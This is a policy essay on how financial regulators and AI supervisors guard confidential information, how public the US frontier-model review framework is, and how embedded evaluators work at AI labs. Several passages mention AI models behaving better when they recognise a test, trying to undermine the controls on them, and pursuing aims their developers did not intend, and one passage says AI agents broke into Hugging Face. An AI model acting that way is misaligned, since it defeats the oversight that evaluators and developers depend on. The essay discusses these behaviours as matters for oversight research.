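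The OCC is part of the Treasury, which had suffered a separate breach a few months earlier. The Stack reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers got in through remote support software from a supplier, BeyondTrust, and reached some unclassified documents and the computer of the Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen. BeyondTrust warned the Treasury on 8 December 2024. Prosecutors later said the intrusion ran from about September to December, so it may have lasted three months. The Treasury sanctioned a hacker in Shanghai in response.

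In 2016 hackers exploited a flaw in EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings, to get unpublished earnings results. Some companies had included these results in test filings, which they submitted to check that the system would accept them. The SEC found and fixed the flaw that year, but didn't realize until August 2017 that someone might have traded on the information. In 2019 it sued nine people and companies, alleging that trades placed before 157 earnings announcements had made at least $4.1 million. The SEC didn't need the real results, because companies could have tested the system just as well with invented figures.

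### Employees and job changes

In 2014 an examiner left the New York Fed for Goldman Sachs, then obtained confidential documents from a former colleague still at the New York Fed. Some concerned a bank he used to examine and Goldman now advised. Goldman found out after about two months, dismissed him and told the authorities. He and his former colleague pleaded guilty to theft of government property, though the OCC now doubts that this offence normally covers such documents. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

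The leak of inspection plans to the audit firm KPMG lasted much longer. In 2015 KPMG hired an official from the PCAOB, the audit regulator, who brought confidential plans with him. Other PCAOB employees then passed on lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to review, and KPMG staff went back over some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The leaks continued until a KPMG partner reported them in early 2017. The firm later paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on training exams.

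These plans were the regulator's own confidential information, and the leak mainly harmed investors, who rely on inspections to catch bad audits. A developer that hired one of an AI supervisor's testers would be just as tempted to obtain the supervisor's private test questions. The supervisor could replace the questions whenever someone who has seen them leaves for a developer. A waiting period before taking such jobs, already a common remedy for regulatory capture, would also help, but would make recruitment harder.

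Staff can also leak information without moving to a new employer. In 2023 an examiner at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sent confidential records to a personal email account. The breach affected about 256,000 consumers and 46 institutions, according to the Federal Reserve OIG (2025), the inspector general for both the Federal Reserve and the CFPB. American Banker's *CFPB still has not notified consumers about data breach* reported that the CFPB had not notified the consumers nearly two months later. The examiner had access to documents not directly related to the job.

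Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Needs a More Robust Insider Risk Management Program* (2026) reports that a now-retired employee at the Federal Reserve's headquarters in Washington began giving sensitive information to Chinese intelligence operatives in 2017. Other insiders have compromised information about bank stress tests. About 56% of the staff there are eligible to see confidential supervisory information, but only the 12% or so with a security clearance must report personal trips abroad, which can be a sign of espionage. The inspector general recommended a strategy against insider threats in 2016, but the Federal Reserve had still not adopted one ten years later. A consultant it hired found that its academic culture made many staff see such precautions as punitive or unnecessary.

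Carmen Segarra's recordings of her superiors at the New York Fed were also an insider leak, and without the recordings the public would know less about how they treated Goldman Sachs. Controls that stopped every leak would protect sensitive documents but also hide misconduct by supervisors. Employees therefore need a lawful way to report misconduct to someone outside the agency who is allowed to read the relevant documents.

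### Why the known cases do not give a leak rate

A leak rate can't be calculated because there are no figures for how many leaks there were or how many there could have been. In four of the seven cases here, someone outside the agency found the leak (Microsoft, BeyondTrust, Goldman and KPMG), so the agencies have probably missed others. If half of all leaks are discovered, the seven cases imply a total of 14, but if only a tenth are discovered, the total is 70.

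It is also unclear how to calculate a leak rate, because the OCC breach could count as one leak, 103 or 150,000, and opportunities for a leak could be counted as agencies, employees or documents. American agencies must tell Congress about major breaches, so they may look more careless than agencies in countries with no reporting requirement. Even an accurate past rate would be a poor guide now, because AI is changing how people attack and defend computers.

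For the same reason, a clean record is weak evidence that a regulator can keep information secure. If a new AI supervisor had a 20% chance of a serious leak each year, it would still have a 51% chance of getting through its first three years without one (0.8³).

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Nobody knows how often information held by regulators leaks, but we can use simple probability to see which choices matter most. If each of the *n* people who hold a document independently has a chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, the chance that nobody leaks it that year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

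| Holders | Chance of a leak in a year if *p* is 1% | If *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 2,500 | Almost 100% | 92% |

These values of *p* are illustrative, but the last row has some basis in practice. Federal Reserve OIG's *Results of Scoping of the Evaluation of the Board’s Practices and Controls* (2026) found that about 2,500 employees could use the Federal Reserve's main computer system for examinations. Staff who supervised the eight most important institutions could open files on 173 other large and foreign ones, and staff who supervised those 173 could open files on the eight, whether or not their work required it. Examiners can restrict a sensitive folder to part of their team, but had done so in only 193 of 2,755 examinations and other supervisory exercises.

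The Federal Reserve's staff defended open access partly because they often compare several banks on the same subject, and an examiner who has seen a problem at one bank will recognize it at another. An AI supervisor would benefit from this too. But the inspector general pointed out that not all staff take part in these comparisons. The Federal Reserve has promised to finish tightening access by the end of June 2027.

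When one agency shares information with others, more agencies hold it. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office, collects reports from banks and gives other agencies bulk access to them. Treasury OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) found that FinCEN had not documented or periodically rechecked whether those agencies needed so much data, and that several had never signed the required agreement. California's Office of Emergency Services could face a similar problem, because it may pass AI incident reports on to legislators and other agencies.

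Keeping a document for longer raises the risk of a leak in the same way as sharing it with more people. If 20 people keep a document for five years, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, the same as if 100 people kept it for one year. Deleting it after the first year would limit the chance to 18%.

### When everything leaks at once

The formula assumes that one person's failure does not affect anyone else's. This was not true in the OCC breach, where one login opened about 103 accounts. Suppose that 100 officials each have a copy of a document, they never leak it themselves, and a hacker has a 1% chance of getting into the email system they share. The chance of a leak is then 1%, much lower than the 63% in the table. But the hacker would also get everything else in the 100 mailboxes, so shared systems make leaks rarer than the formula predicts but much larger.

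A supervisor's document can leak through a break-in to its computer system or through someone who holds a copy. If the chance of a break-in in a given year is *q*, and each of *n* holders has a chance *p* of leaking the document, the chance that it leaks is 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *q* is 5% and *p* is 0.1%, cutting the number of holders from 100 to 20 reduces the risk from 14% to 7%. Cutting it further cannot bring the risk below the 5% chance of a break-in, which the supervisor can avoid only by keeping the file off the system.

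When a supervisor collects the same type of file from ten developers, each developer still keeps its own copy, so the supervisor's copies add a new risk of leaks without reducing the existing one. Holding all ten files also makes the supervisor a more attractive target for hackers, as Wills warned.

### What a thief would gain

The expected loss from a leak depends on how much harm it would do as well as how likely it is. Suppose 20 officials hold a summary of a model's safety tests, each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and a leak would cost the developer and the public $1 million. The expected loss is about $180,000 a year. If one official with the same 1% chance held the model's weights, and their theft would cause $10 billion of harm, the expected loss would be $100 million a year, more than 500 times as much. These amounts are invented too, but with a gap this wide, the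 weights would still carry the greater expected loss even if the supervisor made their theft 100 times less likely.

A summary that describes a weak filter loses most of its value to an attacker once the developer fixes the filter, but stolen weights keep working for as long as the thief has them. Weights are safer only in that they are harder to copy unnoticed. An official can email a summary in seconds, while a frontier model's weights take up so much storage that an alert developer has a good chance of noticing someone copying them.

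### Looking without taking a copy

In July 2026 the three main US bank regulators adopted a common policy on highly sensitive information, set out in the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026). It gives four examples of such information: network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a system), technical details of specific weaknesses, and plans for replacing senior executives. The policy covers both small and large banks.

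The bank first tells examiners which requested documents it considers highly sensitive. Examiners discuss these with the bank and decide how to handle each one. They can read it at the bank, view it remotely on the bank's own system, or accept a redacted version or a summary. If they later decide they need a copy for their records, they can take one with their superiors' approval. BPI, the large banks' trade group, welcomed the policy, saying it makes clear that banks can keep control of such data on their own systems. However, examiners still make the final decision on how each document is handled.

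The regulators also promised to tell banks about serious breaches. The Federal Reserve's press release, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), puts the limit at 72 hours after discovery. The policy's wording is weaker, because the 72 hours begin only when the agency has reason to believe that a breach has occurred and has identified the affected banks. In 2025 the OCC confirmed the break-in on 12 February and two months later was still deciding whether it needed to alert any particular bank. Under the new policy it could have taken just as long without breaking its promise, and banks could not have sued, because the policy gives them no enforceable rights.

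A better rule would require a provisional warning to every company that might be affected. The OCC came close to this in its April letter, when it promised to give banks the email domains found in the stolen messages. A bank could then search its own records for what it had sent to the affected officials, without waiting for the OCC to read 150,000 emails.

### What banks want, and what supervisors could lose

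*Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), also from July, by the securities industry group SIFMA, goes further. It recommends that companies normally keep sensitive files and let regulators view them through a company-run application that records every view and restricts copying, on a shared screen, or in person. If a regulator does take a copy, it should agree in writing with the company on where the copy will be kept, who can open it, and when and how it will be destroyed.

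Most of this is sensible, and some of it is how supervision worked before examiners could receive files electronically. But SIFMA also wants companies to withhold some information completely, including penetration test results and detailed network diagrams where a leak would seriously endanger their operations. It suggests sharing security information through spoken briefings wherever possible. Many of the unresolved findings at Silicon Valley Bank concerned its computer systems, and an examiner who could not read the test results would have to take a bank's word that it had fixed such problems.

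Less drastic limits also make examiners' work harder. If examiners view files on the company's system, the company can see from its logs which files they opened and how long they spent on each. Managers could then guess what the examiners suspect and prepare their answers. SIFMA prefers screenshots to spreadsheets because thieves would find them harder to use, but examiners could not check a formula in a screenshot or rerun a calculation with a more pessimistic assumption. Comparing companies is also difficult if each company's files stay in a different building.

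The most serious drawback of leaving the only copy of a record on a company's computers is that the company could change or lose it before a dispute. A supervisor that wants to fine the company or block a product needs such records to show what the company knew and when.

The kind of digital fingerprint that could show which test questions a supervisor had used would also solve part of this problem. Officials who read a file can take away only its fingerprint, which does not reveal the contents but will not match if the company later produces an altered version. The company could still delete the file, so the law would have to require it to keep the original and let a court infer that a missing file would have counted against it. The supervisor could also insist that only the company's security staff see the log of which files officials opened, unless those staff suspect misuse. Compliance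 would be hard to verify, so examiners may sometimes want to open a few files they do not need, to hide which ones interest them.

### Handling an AI developer's secrets

An AI regulator should decide whether to take a copy of a developer's information by weighing the harm a thief could do with it against its value as evidence. These considerations often favor the same decision. Minutes showing that a board ignored a safety warning would be important evidence in an enforcement case and of little help to an attacker. Theft of the model's weights would be disastrous, and storing a copy of them would do little to help the regulator prove a case.

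| Material | Where officials examine it | What the supervisor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | On the developer's machines | Test results and a fingerprint of the version tested |
| Security plans and known weaknesses | At the developer's offices | The severity of each weakness, the deadline for fixing it and a fingerprint of the file |
| Prompts that defeat a safeguard | At the developer's offices | How many worked, and whether they still work after the repair |
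| Risk assessments and test summaries | On the supervisor's system | A full copy until a fixed date |
| Board minutes and records of decisions | On the supervisor's system | A full copy for as long as a case might need it |

Testing makes the first row harder than it looks, because the supervisor must either run its private questions on the developer's machines, where they could leak, or put the model's weights on its own machines, where they could be stolen. Since writing new questions costs much less than having a model stolen, the supervisor should generally use the developer's machines and replace its questions often. It can reduce the risk of a leak by using a machine at the developer's site that is disconnected from the company's network, and by having its own staff wipe the machine afterwards.

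Some proposals for AI oversight would produce the kind of documents that bank regulators now try not to hold. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares several ways of making developers improve their security. In the strictest, developers would submit security plans and quarterly risk reports to a new institute in the Commerce Department, and the government would inspect their premises and try to break into their systems. A central collection of every frontier developer's security plans, along with the break-in methods that worked, would be a very valuable target for attackers. Inspections don't require developers to hand over documents, so the institute could read each plan on site and store only its decision, and its testers could leave the technical details with the developer.

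Keeping documents at the developer only helps if the developer is secure. Mitch and colleagues warn that companies racing to build better models may think security slows them down too much, and that former employees of AI companies have described a lax attitude to it. If inspectors find that a developer cannot protect its secrets, the regulator should require it to improve its security, because taking a copy would leave the original just as exposed.

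For the files it does take, the supervisor could limit access to the team responsible for each developer and give other staff temporary access when they compare companies. It could restrict every folder by default and open one only when someone gives a reason. At the Federal Reserve, folders are open unless examiners restrict them, which they seldom do. The supervisor could also have managers review their own employees' access every year. The person who reviewed access for the Federal Reserve's headquarters staff did not know what many of them worked on and had to ask hundreds of users why they still needed it. A log of who opened which files would also help the supervisor quickly find out what a spy or hacker had seen.

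Deletion needs more care, because if a supervisor deletes everything quickly, nobody can later check whether it did its job. The review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure was possible only because the Federal Reserve still had its old examination reports and letters. The EU's AI Act already requires officials to delete data they no longer need, while US federal agencies can generally destroy records only on an approved schedule. A schedule could require officials to delete technical attachments once the developer has fixed the weakness, but keep the supervisor's findings, deadlines and decisions for years.

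## What happens when the supervisor's own rules are secret?

Bank examiners keep their findings about individual banks secret, but anyone can read the rules they apply and their rating scale. In 2026 the US government started a review of frontier models and kept the rules secret too.

### How the American review began

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

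The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask whether an unreleased model is covered, let the government examine it, and help choose "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access. The government can have the model for up to 30 days before these partners do. The order does not limit how long the partners can then have the model before public release, though news reports often describe the 30 days as the period before public release.

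The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose review took 50 days could not sue under the order.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and suspended access worldwide, according to *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners for about two weeks. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that developers can hardly regard the process as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic, but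 it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The government also seems to be publishing less about its own tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. The Journal cited unnamed sources. Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish again.

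If there was a pause, it did not cover everything, because CAISI later released assessments of two Chinese models. It produced one of these, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with its British counterpart. Americans can therefore read an official account of a Chinese model's hacking abilities, but the order does not entitle them to one for Mythos 5.

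On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete but declined to describe it. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The next day officials briefed selected companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

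### Sixty pages, all withheld

Protect Democracy tried to get the framework under FOIA, the federal freedom of information law. On 7 August it asked four agencies for the text, the names of participants, the criteria for early access and the legal authority for the programme. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government had launched in July to coordinate fixes for software flaws. It did not ask for the classified tests or the threshold.

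By 1 September two of the agencies had not acknowledged the request, according to a sworn declaration from Protect Democracy (2026). A third had said it could not accept requests as attachments and asked the group to paste its letter into an email. The group sued that day.

Two weeks later the two sides filed jointly to narrow the request to four categories of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* calls this an agreement, but it covered only which records to look for, not whether to release them. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, replying for all four agencies, withheld every record they had found, saying it could not release any of them even in part.

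Its letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record so that a court can review the decision. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the contents:

| Record | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
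| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The exemptions fit some of these records better than others.

- **Exemption 1** protects properly classified information. The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Yet the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified, and the executive order classifies the tests but not the framework. Officials may have classified it later, or it may include a classified passage, such as the threshold. A single passage would justify a redaction, but hardly the loss of all seven pages.
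- **Exemption 3** protects information that another law requires agencies to withhold, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law covers technical information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. It would protect a report of a software flaw more naturally than a procedure that officials wrote themselves.
- **Exemption 4** protects confidential commercial information. The government says it drew the trusted partners from customer lists that developers had submitted in confidence. This is a good reason to withhold names, but not the criteria for choosing among them.
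- **Exemption 5** protects privileged government communications, such as legal advice and discussions before a decision. It suits the draft order better than a finished framework that officials have shown to companies.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November, and there appears to have been no ruling or release of the records by early December. Judges can read withheld records in private, but they usually defer to the government on national security.

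The lawsuit did reveal a little. The messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, so about five weeks before they finished the framework, officials were deciding who could have early access. The government cited only the draft order as the programme's legal authority. The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, either because none exist in writing or because the search missed them.

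### Who knows the rules

The White House has not explained its secrecy in any detail. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether officials were protecting national security or avoiding outside criticism. Security could plausibly justify withholding parts of the framework. A list of trusted partners would show hackers which organisations have a model with dangerous abilities, and a precise threshold would let a developer train a model to score just below it. But neither reason applies to how long a review lasts or who hears an appeal.

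Critics object most to the advantage that secrecy gives some companies. The three labs that commented on the draft knew the most, the companies at the briefing knew less, and other developers had only the news. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Forlini's sources said, however, that some smaller companies were at the briefing.

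A company that missed the briefing has to decide whether to join without knowing what it would be agreeing to. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted this problem. The disadvantage may be smaller for developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt some of these models. But it is risky for a company to rely on an exemption it knows about only from a news report.

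Companies also have unequal access to these models. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that about 100 organisations have early access and that the government has not published any criteria for choosing them. A bank on the list could use a new model to find weaknesses in its own software weeks before its competitors. The Center for American Progress imagines a worse case, in which an administration gives its own party early access before an election and refuses it to the other party. None of these critics has shown that officials favoured anyone, but officials cannot easily prove they were fair while the criteria are secret.

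### Five things a supervisor can keep secret

People who demand "transparency" may mean any of five things: the threshold for review, the procedure, the test methods, the findings, or the fact that a review happened and how it ended. Bank supervisors publish some of these and keep others secret. So do export-control officials, who limit what companies can sell or send abroad, including technology with both civilian and military uses.

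| What could be secret | American AI review | Bank supervision | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for review | Classified; officials share it as they see fit | Public | Public, as technical limits |
| Procedure | Withheld, apart from the outline in the order | Public | Public |
| Test methods | Classified | Mostly public, now including the stress-test models | Classified |
| Findings | No duty to publish | Secret, except for stress-test results | Mostly secret |
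| Existence and outcome | No duty to publish | Public rules on how often examiners visit; public formal orders, private warnings | The company learns the decision; the public mostly sees totals |

De Mooy points out that export rules have for decades included public limits on things such as encryption key length, while the government has kept its methods of assessment classified. A company can check its product against the limit to see whether it needs permission. The AI equivalent might be an amount of computing power or a description of a dangerous ability. Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but a developer can stay just under the limit, or make a model more capable afterwards with training that uses little computing power. De Mooy would therefore use a public computing limit only to decide which models to test for dangerous abilities.

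Export controls were less predictable when the government used them against Anthropic. They normally rely on a public list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have added model weights to that list, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Anthropic therefore had no published limit to check Fable 5 against.

The procedure is the hardest part to justify keeping secret, because deadlines and rights of appeal are of almost no use to an attacker but matter a great deal to a developer. The order doesn't specify when the 30 days begin, whether officials can extend them or what happens when they run out. De Mooy proposes that the developer should then be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

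Secrecy is easiest to defend for the test methods, because it makes a test harder to game. But the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside can then catch a mistake. It suggests that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money, should assess the standards in private.

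**The findings.** Like those on Silicon Valley Bank, some findings would help an attacker and others would not.

If the government disclosed even the existence of a review before a model's release, competitors could infer that a powerful new model was nearly ready. After the release, the government could state that it reviewed the model, how long the review took and whether it imposed conditions. In June the public learned from OpenAI that officials had asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6.

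Keeping a supervisor's rules secret does more damage than keeping its findings secret. When the rules are public, outsiders can criticise a threshold that is too lenient, and a company can object when officials ignore a deadline, even if the findings stay secret. Publishing findings under secret rules helps much less, because outsiders cannot tell what a pass means.

### What official checks can catch

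Review by someone with access to the supervisor's records can partly make up for the lack of public scrutiny. Each kind of check catches some failures and misses others.

Legislators can ask whether a programme has a legal basis, and those on the relevant committees can read classified material. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill De Mooy mentions, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and committees about serious incidents. Reports to legislators could expose favouritism or a programme that has outgrown its purpose, but they are less likely to expose a badly designed cyber test, because few legislators or their staff could recognize one. Legislators who learn of a problem in a classified briefing cannot tell voters about it, and a majority that supports the president may prefer not to ask about problems.

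An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, can read individual files and interview staff. This is the best way to find out whether officials followed their own procedure, for instance by comparing two similar models that they treated differently. But inspectors general usually investigate after the fact, and they can only recommend changes. An agency may put those changes off for years, as the Federal Reserve did with its strategy against insider threats. A president can also dismiss inspectors general, and the White House offices that helped design the AI framework do not have one.

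Appeals work faster because a developer with a delayed model has a strong reason to complain. An appeal could correct a faulty test, a missed deadline or a condition that makes no sense. However, no developer will appeal against a decision that is too lenient, so appeals can only make a supervisor more lenient. A developer may also keep quiet about an unfair decision if it needs the same officials to approve its next model. De Mooy wants developers to receive written reasons for decisions and to be able to appeal to a different authority.

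The supervisor can publish yearly statistics without revealing technical detail. They would show whether it was reviewing models at all, how long reviews took and how often it imposed restrictions. But averages can hide unequal treatment. Suppose officials review ten models from large labs in 20 days each and two from small companies in 60 days each. The average is about 27 days, which looks acceptable under a 30-day limit. Publishing the number of late reviews would reveal that there were two, but not which companies were affected. With so few developers, a more detailed breakdown could identify those companies, which is a good reason to delay publishing it until the models are on sale. Statistics also cannot show whether the supervisor approved a model it should have stopped.

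Releasing records after a fixed time could reveal that kind of mistake, because outsiders could compare what officials knew with what the model later did. They could also check whether a decision followed the rules. Choosing the delay is difficult. The 25 years that the OCC proposed for bank records would be far too long for AI. After a year or two, most findings about a model's safeguards would be of little use to an attacker, though the supervisor would still have to remove any prompts that get a model to help with weapons.

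FOIA is a poor substitute for a fixed release date. The federal backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer even simple ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*. A requester also has to know what to ask for, and the agency initially decides what to withhold. With a fixed date, the agency would have to justify keeping a record secret for longer, even if nobody had requested it.

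## Can independent evaluators give the public grounds for trust?

Legislators and inspectors general can check a secret government programme, but the public then has to trust one set of officials to watch another. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to try an alternative, in which researchers from outside organisations work on their premises, see material the public cannot, and publish conclusions about it. These embedded evaluators form a middle tier between the public and a supervisor, although none of the laws now in force gives them a right to be there.

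### Does openness make people more trusting?

Governments often publish information to win trust, but experiments provide only limited evidence that this works. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013) ran similar sets of three experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea for *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*. Greater transparency had only a weak effect on trust, and sometimes reduced it. The negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. The researchers attributed this to cultural differences, such as how readily people accept unequal power, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for the experiments to confirm this.

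De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2014), in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, gave people short descriptions of how representatives had made a decision about a school, varying how open the process was. Openness could make people more willing to accept the procedure, but so could a careful explanation after a decision made in private. Letting people watch the whole process worked better than such an explanation only if they saw something close to an ideal debate, with participants weighing each other's arguments on the merits.

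These results are encouraging for embedded evaluators, who also work in private and explain themselves afterwards. But both experiments measured how people felt about the decision makers, not whether those feelings were justified, so a skilful explanation of a bad decision might have had the same effect.

In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that it is a mistake to aim for more trust, because people who trust a dishonest or incompetent institution are worse off than those who don't. She thinks the aim should be for people to trust institutions that are honest, competent and reliable, and to distrust the rest. Suppose half the public trusts a careful AI developer and half trusts a careless one. An advertising campaign that raised both figures to 70% would increase trust without improving anyone's judgement. A good evaluation might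 raise the first figure to 70% and lower the second to 30%, which would improve the public's judgement while leaving average trust unchanged.

O'Neill doubts that disclosure alone gives the public grounds for trust. Publishing more information reduces secrecy, but the information can still mislead, and people who know their words will be public may write evasively. American bank supervisors' orders contained more boilerplate once they were public. Few readers have the time or knowledge to check a long technical document. She wants institutions to account for their work to independent people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it.

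Many Americans seem to want something similar. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about seven in ten wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 59% of U.S. adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. Most of the AI experts Pew surveyed had similar doubts about both. These surveys came before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so opinion may have shifted. By O'Neill's standard, low confidence is a problem only if the companies and the government are more trustworthy than people think.

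### What evaluators can see from inside

Outsiders have tested frontier models for years, and OpenAI has given some of them early versions of its models since GPT-4. But many tests took place shortly before release, on a finished model, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what these miss. A model can do serious harm before release, while only its developer is using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as how it responds when a model misbehaves. And a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual. Apollo, a safety lab that is now one of OpenAI's evaluators, has an interest in concluding that embedded evaluators are necessary, but it is hard to see how anyone could judge a company's procedures by testing its product.

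Anthropic's arrangement is the broader of the two. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has given a METR team "employee-like access" so that someone outside the company can judge the evidence it does not publish. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic compares them to the examiners bank supervisors station inside the largest banks.

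OpenAI announced its pilot a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and agreed a separate subject with each. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study the computations inside models.

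The main terms differ as follows.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, safety practices and incidents | A narrower subject agreed with each assessor |
| Who chose the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Payment | None, but free use of AI models | None for Transluce, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to speak as they would to colleagues | Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved |
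| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Control over publication | No veto | Can request a delay |
| Right to say that something is missing | Yes, and whether the redaction was justified | Yes, and how it affected the conclusions |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce does not have comparable access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards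 exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Two of the restrictions could hide what outsiders most need to know. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything substantive, so an engineer worried about a manager's decision would probably not get in touch. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). That stops evaluators from repeating gossip, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

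The other restriction covers OpenAI's unreleased models. Transluce will have access to at least one of them but is not allowed to publish any results about it. An embedded evaluator can add the most on unreleased models, because anyone can test a released model to some extent.

Delays in publication are easier to defend. In principles published in September, OpenAI asks assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish their findings, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but not for a finding that managers ignored a test result.

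Goodfire looks more like a contractor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less reason for confidence than an assessment written for outsiders.

### One evaluator, four companies

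METR had already tried a different design, assessing several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR spent a month examining the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR then published the report, saying that, except where it noted otherwise, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

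Assessing companies jointly rather than separately lets the evaluator apply one standard to all of them during the same weeks. It also makes it harder for a company to explain why it won't share something its competitors have shared. But a joint assessment covers only companies that agree to take part, which the most careless developers have the least reason to do.

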